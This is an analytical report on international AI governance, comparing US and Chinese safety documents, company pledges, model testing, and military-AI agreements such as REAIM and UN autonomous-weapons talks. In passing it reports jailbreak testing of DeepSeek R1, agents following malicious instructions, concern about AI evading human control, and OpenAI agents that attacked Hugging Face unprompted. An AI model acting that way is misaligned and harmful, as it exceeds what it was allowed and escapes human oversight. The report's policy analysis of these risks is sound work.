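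Britain is relying most on its power to convene other countries. Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to draw up a single set of global principles for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 30 November, Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). His plan is based on four principles of oversight and faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within Britain and a tight schedule, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

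The G20 is poorly suited to a plan meant to work without Washington, because the group normally adopts its declarations by consensus and the United States, like China, is a member that could block one. Beijing may also doubt that Britain is neutral, because Burnham used the same UN speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*) and Britain belongs to Pax Silica. Singapore's meeting of scientists needed no such consensus, but it also required much less of governments.

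Some evidence suggests that convening can influence China over a longer period. Britain commissioned Bengio's international scientific report, and participants in the July discussion said that the report's three risk categories now appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, a middle power helped shape how Chinese regulators sort AI risks without a treaty or American permission. But the categories do not oblige anyone to withhold a dangerous model, and China could have borrowed them for its own convenience.

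Chatham House's gloomier analysis suggests that durable governance of AI may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is worse for governments than coordinating. If so, officials who had met before the crisis and could read one another's incident reports would be able to respond sooner, even if Washington and Beijing had ignored their work until then.

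## Do Western and Chinese documents mean the same thing?

The shared responsibility principle does not specify what one state owes another. A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration could hold any of three views on that question.

On the narrowest view, each state is responsible for its own developers, China for Moonshot and DeepSeek and the United States for OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither owes the other more than competent regulation at home. Coordination is enough for this, and Sheehan's "safety in parallel" is close to this view.

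A more demanding view is that states owe one another joint action because the harm crosses borders. Each state would have to warn the others of accidents, help to investigate them and perhaps take part in shared tests. This would require at least a channel for reporting incidents, and the shared tests would also require collaboration.

Duties could also vary with capability and wealth, as in climate agreements. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries. In AI, the leading states would accept stricter limits and pay for testing and training elsewhere. Governments would have to agree on how to rank countries, and China's place would be disputed. By capability, China ranks second and would have nearly the same duties as the United States. By income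 per person, it ranks much lower, and it has long negotiated as a developing country in climate talks.

Suppose a criminal gang uses an open-weight Chinese model to shut down a hospital in Kenya. On the narrow view, China should find out whether the developer tested the model properly. If states have a duty to act together, China should also tell Kenya what it learns and help contain the attack. If more capable states have greater duties, China and the United States should already have been helping Kenya protect its hospitals.

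China's promises of training and equipment for developing countries fit the climate model best. Some Chinese scholars also have joint action in mind. A March 2026 report on the misuse of AI by non-state groups, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has one chapter on domestic measures and another with "shared responsibility" in its title. The Bletchley text doesn't settle the matter, and what governments write for their own citizens and companies is probably a better guide to their intentions.

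### Comparing 44 documents

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 such documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. The set included regulations, technical standards, an executive order on AI, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country said at home. They selected 430 passages, labelled each by the risk or governance method it covered, then graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic.

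A "strong" grade meant that most or all of the material showed agreement. "Moderate" meant some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
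| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agree most on goals that no government would dispute, such as making AI reliable. The topics graded as moderate agreement matter more for the talks, and the level of agreement within them varies widely. Under dangerous capabilities, Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong agreement about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more in the United States.

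Both countries wanted developers to test models before and after release, and both wanted standard tests. But Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content, and American ones on abilities that threaten national security. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, differed in a similar way. The American requirements were mainly for powerful general-purpose models, while the Chinese ones covered AI systems of all kinds.

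Registration also had a different purpose in each country. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. China required companies to register services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Only China would therefore have required a company to register a small chatbot with a large audience, and only the United States would have required it to report a huge model that it used only internally.

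The two sides' sources also differ in kind. Of the 189 American passages, 161 (85 percent) came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Of the 241 Chinese passages, only 82 (34 percent) came from party or state bodies, and 115 (48 percent) came from companies. On some topics the comparison is therefore between the US government and Chinese businesses. For robustness, a system's ability to keep working in unusual conditions, the researchers compared a NIST framework with a white paper from Alibaba and another from industry.

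The grades are judgements, and another team might have graded a borderline topic differently. Two researchers graded each topic separately and settled their differences by discussion, but the team did not calculate a formal agreement score. The researchers collected the texts in April 2024 and included no European documents, so their results can't show whether China agrees with liberal democracies in general.

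### Dangerous chemicals as content and as capability

Two countries can name the same danger but test for different things, as with hazardous chemicals. Siddiqui and colleagues found these in a 2024 safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, which listed them under "content security" in a group of legal violations that also included gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much further someone could get toward a chemical weapon with an AI system than with the internet alone.

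A content test checks whether the model produces forbidden text. A capability test compares people who have the model with people who don't. A model that repeats a passage from a library book could fail a content test but pass a capability test. Another model might refuse every question that names a poison but still help a chemist solve the practical problems of making one, which a content test could miss. If American and Chinese officials told each other that their models had "passed chemical safety testing", both could be telling the truth but still mislead each other, because they might mean different tests.

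The gap has since narrowed. CAICT later moved the category under a heading about red lines, and in 2026 it added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Translation can also cause confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" (preventing accidents) and "security" (preventing deliberate attacks). One national standard uses "security" in its own English title, while translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" because the text mostly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems. An American official who reads only the standard's own title could expect it to be about hacking.

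### What quotations from experts can show

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares people's public statements. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk", used a similar procedure in English, and prioritized statements by senior scientists, officials and people likely to advise governments.

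Chinese and American warnings about AI sound alike. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate committee that AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. The texts differed mostly on speech and institutions. Chinese texts also treated content that violates "core socialist values" as a security risk, and American ones gave a large role to the new US AI Safety Institute.

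But Wasil and Durgin were looking for people who acknowledged extreme risks, and say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of leading Chinese scientists and 50% of leading American ones had warned about loss of control. A researcher could still collect five striking quotations from each country, and the two lists would look the same. The collection shows that some influential people in both countries use the same concepts, but not how many do or whether their governments listen.

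A written warning may lead to little, as one of the quotations shows. In early 2024 TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, issued a document telling companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The committee then used the document as the basis for a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The warning does not appear in the standard's requirements or its list of 31 safety risks. The list also omits weapons and cyberattacks.

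Wasil and Durgin also noted that China had no AI safety institute. China has since gained the AI Safety and Development Association, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The extreme risks reappeared in another TC260 document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses version 2.0, which pairs nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures. The framework's drafters worried that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. They also wrote that open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to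 train malicious models, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of that danger.

On weapons, the drafters came closer to the American idea of capability, since they wrote about losing control of both "knowledge and capabilities". But one of their remedies was to keep sensitive material out of the training data, which treats the danger as coming mainly from that data. For open-weight models, they proposed little more than stronger assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others.

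Framework 2.0 is voluntary guidance, but Sheehan and Singer take it seriously because TC260 turned parts of version 1.0 into technical standards within about a year. They also think version 2.0 is mainly for a Chinese audience. TC260 published it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and China took a much vaguer proposal to the UN the week after. If Beijing had wanted only to impress foreigners, it would probably have taken the more detailed document there instead.

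TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September, ten days before a meeting between Xi and Trump. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control. The framework also describes a jump in automated cyberattacks and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The same document calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority".

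Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework isn't law, but regulators can measure companies against it. Some binding rules may follow. In July 2026 Chinese authorities approved work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to a weekly digest from China's national engineering centre for industrial control security.

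Chinese institutions differ in how they rank these dangers. CAICT, which runs many of the country's model tests, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Ten months later, the same newsletter reported that the country's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control. Sheehan and Singer expect the main purpose of China's binding rules to remain controlling political content. The 2025 standard fits that pattern, because regulators use it when they register AI services, and the first heading in its list of risks is content that violates core socialist values.

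### Current American and European rules

Biden's order was the fullest official American statement on testing models for weapons and hacking, and nothing as broad has replaced it. In June 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier AI that begins a classified process for evaluating models, focused on cybersecurity. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes that process as voluntary, contested and incomplete, and says that no single American agency is clearly responsible for model evaluation. *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026) reports that the White House published the framework in March to counter what David Sacks called a "patchwork" of state rules.

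US documents are now narrower than those Siddiqui and colleagues compared, while Chinese documents have moved towards the concerns in Biden's order. A new comparison might still find moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, but for almost the opposite reasons.

European rules are the most binding of the three on frontier risks. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three also appear in China's recent frameworks, but as official advice rather than legal requirements.

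### Company promises and test results

Chinese and Western companies have made similar promises. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Zhipu joined Western developers in pledging to manage severe risks. That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment found the wording close to that of the Seoul pledges. The companies promised to search their models for severe threats, to be open about the models' abilities and limits, and to give staff responsibility for security. In July 2025 the organisers issued a second version that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported. DeepSeek did not sign it.

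AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. American companies have published more, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had "weak teeth". Some had no numerical thresholds, no truly independent audits or no clear rule about who decides.

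DeepSeek released R1-0528 five months after signing the December commitments. US government testers could jailbreak the model far more easily than its American counterparts, and they found that agents built on it were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. This didn't strictly break DeepSeek's promise, because the company had agreed to look for dangers and describe them, not to meet any particular refusal rate. Promises of that kind are easy to match across countries because they specify so little about results.

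The US government was testing a rival's product, so its findings call for caution, but Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. CAICT reported in November 2025 that most of the coding models it examined lacked safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to the newsletter ChinAI, companies register to take part in CAICT's 2026 assessments, so these won't cover every developer, and one that expects to do badly can stay out.

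In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had since improved among the models the consultancy monitors, but that there had been no progress on loss of control. In October, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model it replaced had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still much better at hacking.

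American models refuse dangerous requests more reliably than Chinese ones, so American companies have better kept their promises on misuse. But refusal tests measure only what a model does when a person asks for something harmful, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without being asked. Neither American nor Chinese companies have published tests for loss of control that would justify much confidence.

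### Agreement on practice without agreement on values

Researchers from Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the University of Cambridge argued in a 2020 paper that written agreement might still be useful even if the two sides sign for different reasons. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott calls the paper "fairly remarkable" and little noticed outside academia.

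They first claim that mistrust between China and the West comes more from misunderstanding, and less from deep disagreement, than people suppose. One of their examples is China's 2017 AI plan. They read the Chinese text as setting the goal of becoming "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some English versions had "the world's primary" centre, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told an audience that China meant to dominate the industry.

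The second claim concerns disagreements that remain after the translations are right. The researchers draw on two ideas. Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement", from law, describes people who reach the same verdict in a case while disagreeing about the underlying theory. John Rawls' "overlapping consensus", from political philosophy, describes groups that support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a Buddhist and a Western liberal may both oppose torture although they think differently about the self. So governments should look for shared rules on particular practices without trying to reconcile their philosophies.

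Critics of this approach reply that rules without a shared justification become thin and fragile. The Cambridge and Beijing researchers think a rule is sturdier when several traditions support it, because it survives if people stop accepting one of the arguments for it. That seems right when the rule is specific. A communist and a liberal would understand "Do not help anyone to make a nerve agent" in the same way, but they would interpret "Prevent harm" differently. *Lost in Translation* (2026) gives some evidence of this difficulty, since many participants in the study said that common AI ethics frameworks fail in other countries because they contain particular cultural assumptions about harm, fairness and what is appropriate.

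Privacy is a fair test of the argument because Siddiqui and colleagues graded the overlap there as weak. However, they did not examine China's Personal Information Protection Law, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden some agreement. The 2025 standard also requires companies to obtain people's consent before training a model on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and any menu option for this must be within four clicks of the main screen. European law sometimes lets companies use personal data without consent, so the Chinese rule is stricter on paper. The Georgetown translators doubt that it is enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

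China and Europe could thus agree on how companies should treat personal data, even if China wants orderly markets and Europe wants to protect individual rights. But the standard applies to companies that offer AI services to the public. It places no limit on the police, so agreement on it would not cover the state surveillance in Xinjiang that Western critics object to most.

Content control is harder, because the practice itself includes a value judgement about what a model should refuse. The 2025 standard and a Western safety test use much the same method. Testers write questions that a model should refuse, ask them and count the failures. The Chinese test bank must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 400 on the eight kinds of content listed under core socialist values, which range from terrorism and pornography to "harming the national image". When the campaign group Human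 Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model avoided answering, which a Chinese regulator would count as a success and a Western tester as a failure.

The Chinese rules also limit refusals. Companies must also keep at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, including some about China's political system and history. This guards against a model that avoids every sensitive subject, but the state still decides which answers are acceptable.

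The two countries could exchange test questions about pathogens or hacking without settling any of this, as long as they reported the results for each danger separately. A single safety score would be nearly useless to a foreign reader. Under the Chinese standard, a model passes if at least 90 percent of its sampled output is free of all 31 risks. The standard requires only 20 questions on some of those risks in a bank of 2,000, so a model could fail every question about one of them and still score 99 percent.

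## Responsible use of military AI and human control of weapons

The shared responsibility principle is hardest to apply to military AI. Testing a chatbot for biological risks may delay its release by a few days, but waiting for a person to approve a weapon's use could lose an army a battle. Armies also keep secret how their weapons work, which makes it hard for rivals to check their promises. The Bletchley Declaration left out military AI, and governments have instead addressed it at three summits, in two understandings between American and Chinese presidents, and in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

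### The three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments could endorse a non-binding text at each summit. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares support for the three texts.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
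|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five governments attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 endorsed the declaration on the last day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's undated list, *A Coruña Declaration*, has 45. Even with the later endorsements, support is well below the level in Seoul.

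The 45 countries that endorsed the text include 22 of the EU's 27 members, as well as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Ukraine also endorsed it, during a war that both sides fight largely with drones. Three of the endorsers, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons.

### The commitments in the 2026 text

The states that endorsed REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) accept that people and governments, not machines, are legally and ethically responsible for what military AI does, so a commander could not excuse an unlawful strike by blaming the software. They also agree that AI systems advising commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement.

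The practical commitments cover a weapon from design to use. States would test AI systems for defined tasks before deploying them and review new weapons under international law. Operators would learn each system's capabilities and limits. Armies would keep records that let investigators reconstruct mistakes, and set clear chains of command so that a named person is accountable for each operation.

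The endorsers also favour voluntary confidence-building measures, which are limited steps that lower the chance of misreading a rival. They could share their methods of legal review, run joint table-top exercises, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Several of these measures must be consistent with national security, which each state judges for itself.

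Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be the only ones bound by them. The dilemma fits some of the commitments better than others. An army has its own reasons to test its drones and train its operators, since a faulty drone may attack friendly troops. These precautions resemble the 2.5 case in the earlier two-country example, where each side gains by acting alone. A rule that delayed every strike until a person approved it would be closer to the 1.5 case, but the A Coruña text contains no such rule.

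It also leaves out nuclear weapons. Two years earlier, the states endorsing the Seoul text had called for human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body connected with the summits, had recommended a binding agreement to keep human control over such decisions. It also wanted a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, but RSIS notes that governments adopted none of the three.

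### Why governments stayed out

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* includes one explanation of the American refusal from an unfriendly source, the Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang. Jin argues that Washington fears international rules would slow its forces and erode their technological lead, would rather write rules with allies than with China, and wants to stay ambiguous about autonomous weapons.

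His first point is weaker than it looks, because the text was not binding and the United States had endorsed the previous two. The change of president probably explains more. *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy early in 2026 to make the American military an "AI-first" force. Hegseth said the aim was to win the race. An administration with that aim had little reason to endorse a list of cautions, even voluntary ones. The United States also declined to join its own allies at the summit, which fits badly with Jin's claim that Washington prefers to write rules with allies.

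China's delegate, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, urged governments to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage". He wanted weapon systems to remain under human control and the UN to help govern them. He also said that China would keep equipping its forces with AI but would not enter an arms race. Most of these positions are compatible with the text China declined to endorse, so they do not explain the refusal.

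Jin offers reasons here too, though he does not speak for the government. He says that China found "responsible use" too vague and saw nothing in the text to offset the advantage of countries that started earlier. He adds that China is catching up in military AI and wants to stay free to develop it. He attributes a similar motive to Washington, except that it wants to protect a lead. He thinks both countries also doubted that anyone could verify such rules, and each suspected that the other would cheat.

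Some American allies hesitated for a different reason. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments wary of signing joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear in those weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before.

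The five EU members missing from Spain's list are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All but Slovakia border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they may not have wanted to limit their weapons or take a different position from the United States. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed the text.

### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. CCTV repeated it in October 2026, so Beijing evidently still supports it with a different American president in office.

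The understanding covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps that lead to it. If an AI system monitoring satellite images wrongly reported incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide ordered retaliation, neither government would have violated the understanding, because a human made the decision. The Seoul wording would have covered the warning system too, because a warning informs the decision. China did not endorse that wording, but it accepted the narrower one in Lima two months later.

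Neither the United States nor China has been willing to go further at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The two governments seem to prefer wording they agreed on together to conditions that other states helped to write.

### The 2026 understanding on military decisions

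President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in decisions involving military AI, or SI in the administration's term (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent described the agreement inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which covers decisions as minor as which truck carries fuel to which base. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a "major military operation". These narrower versions might not cover a drone that kills three soldiers on its own, since few officers would call one drone strike a major operation.

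The written record contains less than his account. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026). The phrase expresses a general principle about AI, and a reader who had not heard Bessent would not read it as a military commitment.

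American diplomats were also more cautious than Bessent. At a UN conference in Geneva that week, they said the presidents had *discussed* the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

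The 2026 understanding covers many more weapons than the one from Lima, but it is weaker because it rests on one minister's memory of a conversation, and he is not responsible for the armed forces. The two presidents may well agree in substance, since Li had asked in Spain nine months earlier for human control of weapons. But a future official trying to hold China or the United States to the agreement would have no text to quote.

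### What "human control" leaves undefined

Governments use the phrase "human control" for at least three arrangements. In the first, a person approves each strike. In the second, a person watches the weapon and can stop it. In the third, a person chooses an area and a type of target, launches the weapon and leaves the rest to the software.

An officer could send out fifty drones with orders to destroy any tank they find in a valley during the next hour. The officer's order would satisfy Bessent's rule that a human must take part in launching a major operation. But no person would choose which tanks to hit, so the drones would fit the UN's description of autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. The United States and China could therefore both keep the November understanding and still build the weapons that most other governments want to regulate.

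China's definition is also narrow. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Fifty drones with a working recall button would lack at least one of those features. The A Coruña endorsers avoid a fixed definition and say the right degree of human involvement depends on the situation, the function, the technology and the operator's training and fatigue. This is sensible advice for an army, but it doesn't give foreign governments a clear standard for judging whether the army has complied.

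Human approval can also be a very weak safeguard. The Guardian cites investigative reports that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. A hundred officers sharing the work would have six minutes for each, which might be enough to look at other evidence. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that requires a human but sets no minimum time, information or power to refuse.

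Errors can enter intelligence before anyone is asked to approve an action. CCTV relayed a September 2026 CNN report that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. American forces took the ship for a nuclear threat and prepared to board it, but an officer checked the intelligence just before they acted and found the mistake. Having a human involved was not enough, since the analyst had passed the error on. The officer's review worked only because it went back to the source.

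The last difficulty is verifying compliance. A drone that asks permission before firing may look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference is a software setting. An army could change that setting in minutes, so inspectors who saw the safer version in peacetime could not know which one would be used in a war. Records of each strike would help, but the A Coruña endorsers promise only to keep such records, not to show them to a rival. Methods of verifying agreements on AI are also still experimental.

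War also gives armies a reason to drop the requirement for human approval. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, the operator cannot approve a strike, and the army must either give up using the drone or let it choose targets by itself. The nuclear understanding avoids this problem because no president wants to delegate the order to launch. A few minutes of human thought are worth the delay before a nuclear launch, but in drone combat the delay can decide who wins.

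### The UN talks after the 2026 deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Governments missed that deadline on 21 November without having begun treaty negotiations.

The conference met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Panama and New Zealand led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The group puts the worldwide figure at 130, according to Edwards's *US will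 say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

On the final day of UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. That law requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Supporters of a treaty answer that the law's drafters assumed a person would make those judgements. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose behaviour humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His proposal would define which decisions to restrict much more precisely than either American-Chinese understanding does.

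In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the last night of drafting from the perspective of the treaty's supporters. On Friday the text still called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". After a series of concessions, the draft at two in the morning was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer included the prohibitions.

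A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide, again by consensus, whether it is binding, which leaves the United States and Russia each with a veto. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to settle the mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed that proposal because states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months, she said.

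The Guardian listed China with Iran, Ukraine and several European states as supporting or willing to accept a new protocol. This may overstate China's support, because China could expect Russia to block the protocol, and China's own definition would exempt most weapons. Even so, China was closer to the majority on this question than the United States was.

### Norms or blocs

Supporters of the REAIM summits hope that a declaration by willing states will gradually change what other armies regard as normal. RSIS thinks the middle powers that founded REAIM can keep it going without the superpowers. The Netherlands and South Korea have already taken its ideas to the General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. A declaration can also affect how endorsers buy weapons. If 45 governments required the same kind of testing before buying a weapon, manufacturers elsewhere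 would have a commercial reason to do that testing. But endorsers do not have to report what they have done, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any army has changed its conduct.

Campaigners often look to the treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. Talks under the same weapons convention failed to ban the mines in 1996, so Canada and other governments negotiated a ban outside it a year later. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave. Four of those five are also missing from the Spanish list. Løvold wants supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to negotiate outside the convention too. That could produce clear rules, but the departures from the mine ban suggest that states near a dangerous neighbour will keep them only while they feel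 safe without the weapon.

Critics fear that declarations by like-minded states deepen the divide between rival blocs. Jin reports that China saw ideological bias in parts of the A Coruña text and thought the text could entrench Western dominance. Between the Hague and Seoul summits, the list of endorsers grew but China dropped out, which gives the critics' view some support.

A government's position on military AI seems to depend more on which weapons it expects to need than on whether it is a democracy. In 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the voluntary text in Spain. Kenya and Georgia, both founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, did endorse it, as did Pakistan, one of Beijing's closest partners. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also endorsed it, but later resisted a binding law in Geneva. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand supported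 a binding law there, though they had not endorsed the voluntary text.

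## Does technical cooperation strengthen a rival?

A technique that makes an AI model safer can also make it more capable, so sharing safety work can help a rival. Most advocates of talks with China nevertheless assume that engineers can share such work without giving away the abilities or secrets behind a powerful model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a chatbot's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the chatbot less likely to give harmful answers, but also much more useful. An American company that taught a Chinese one to use the technique well would be improving a competitor's product.

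Ordinary scientific cooperation has already strengthened Chinese AI. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft Research Asia, a lab Microsoft set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a leading Chinese AI company. In 2015 a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, a design that let engineers everywhere train much deeper neural networks. But this was general AI research, so it doesn't show whether rivals can keep safety work separate from such research.

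### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues considered what could go wrong if rivals worked together on AI safety. They describe four risks:

- The work could make AI in general more capable, including at dangerous tasks.
- It could help the rival more than it helps its partner, which matters most to the country that is ahead.
- It could expose secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack would do, for example, researchers may need to know where a country's networks are weak.
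- It could give a partner openings for harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides write together.

They then graded four areas of research against these risks. The first is verification mechanisms, which are ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The others are protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

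| Area | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Openings for harm | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Checks claims without improving the model, but may reveal details of hardware |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Record what both sides already know |
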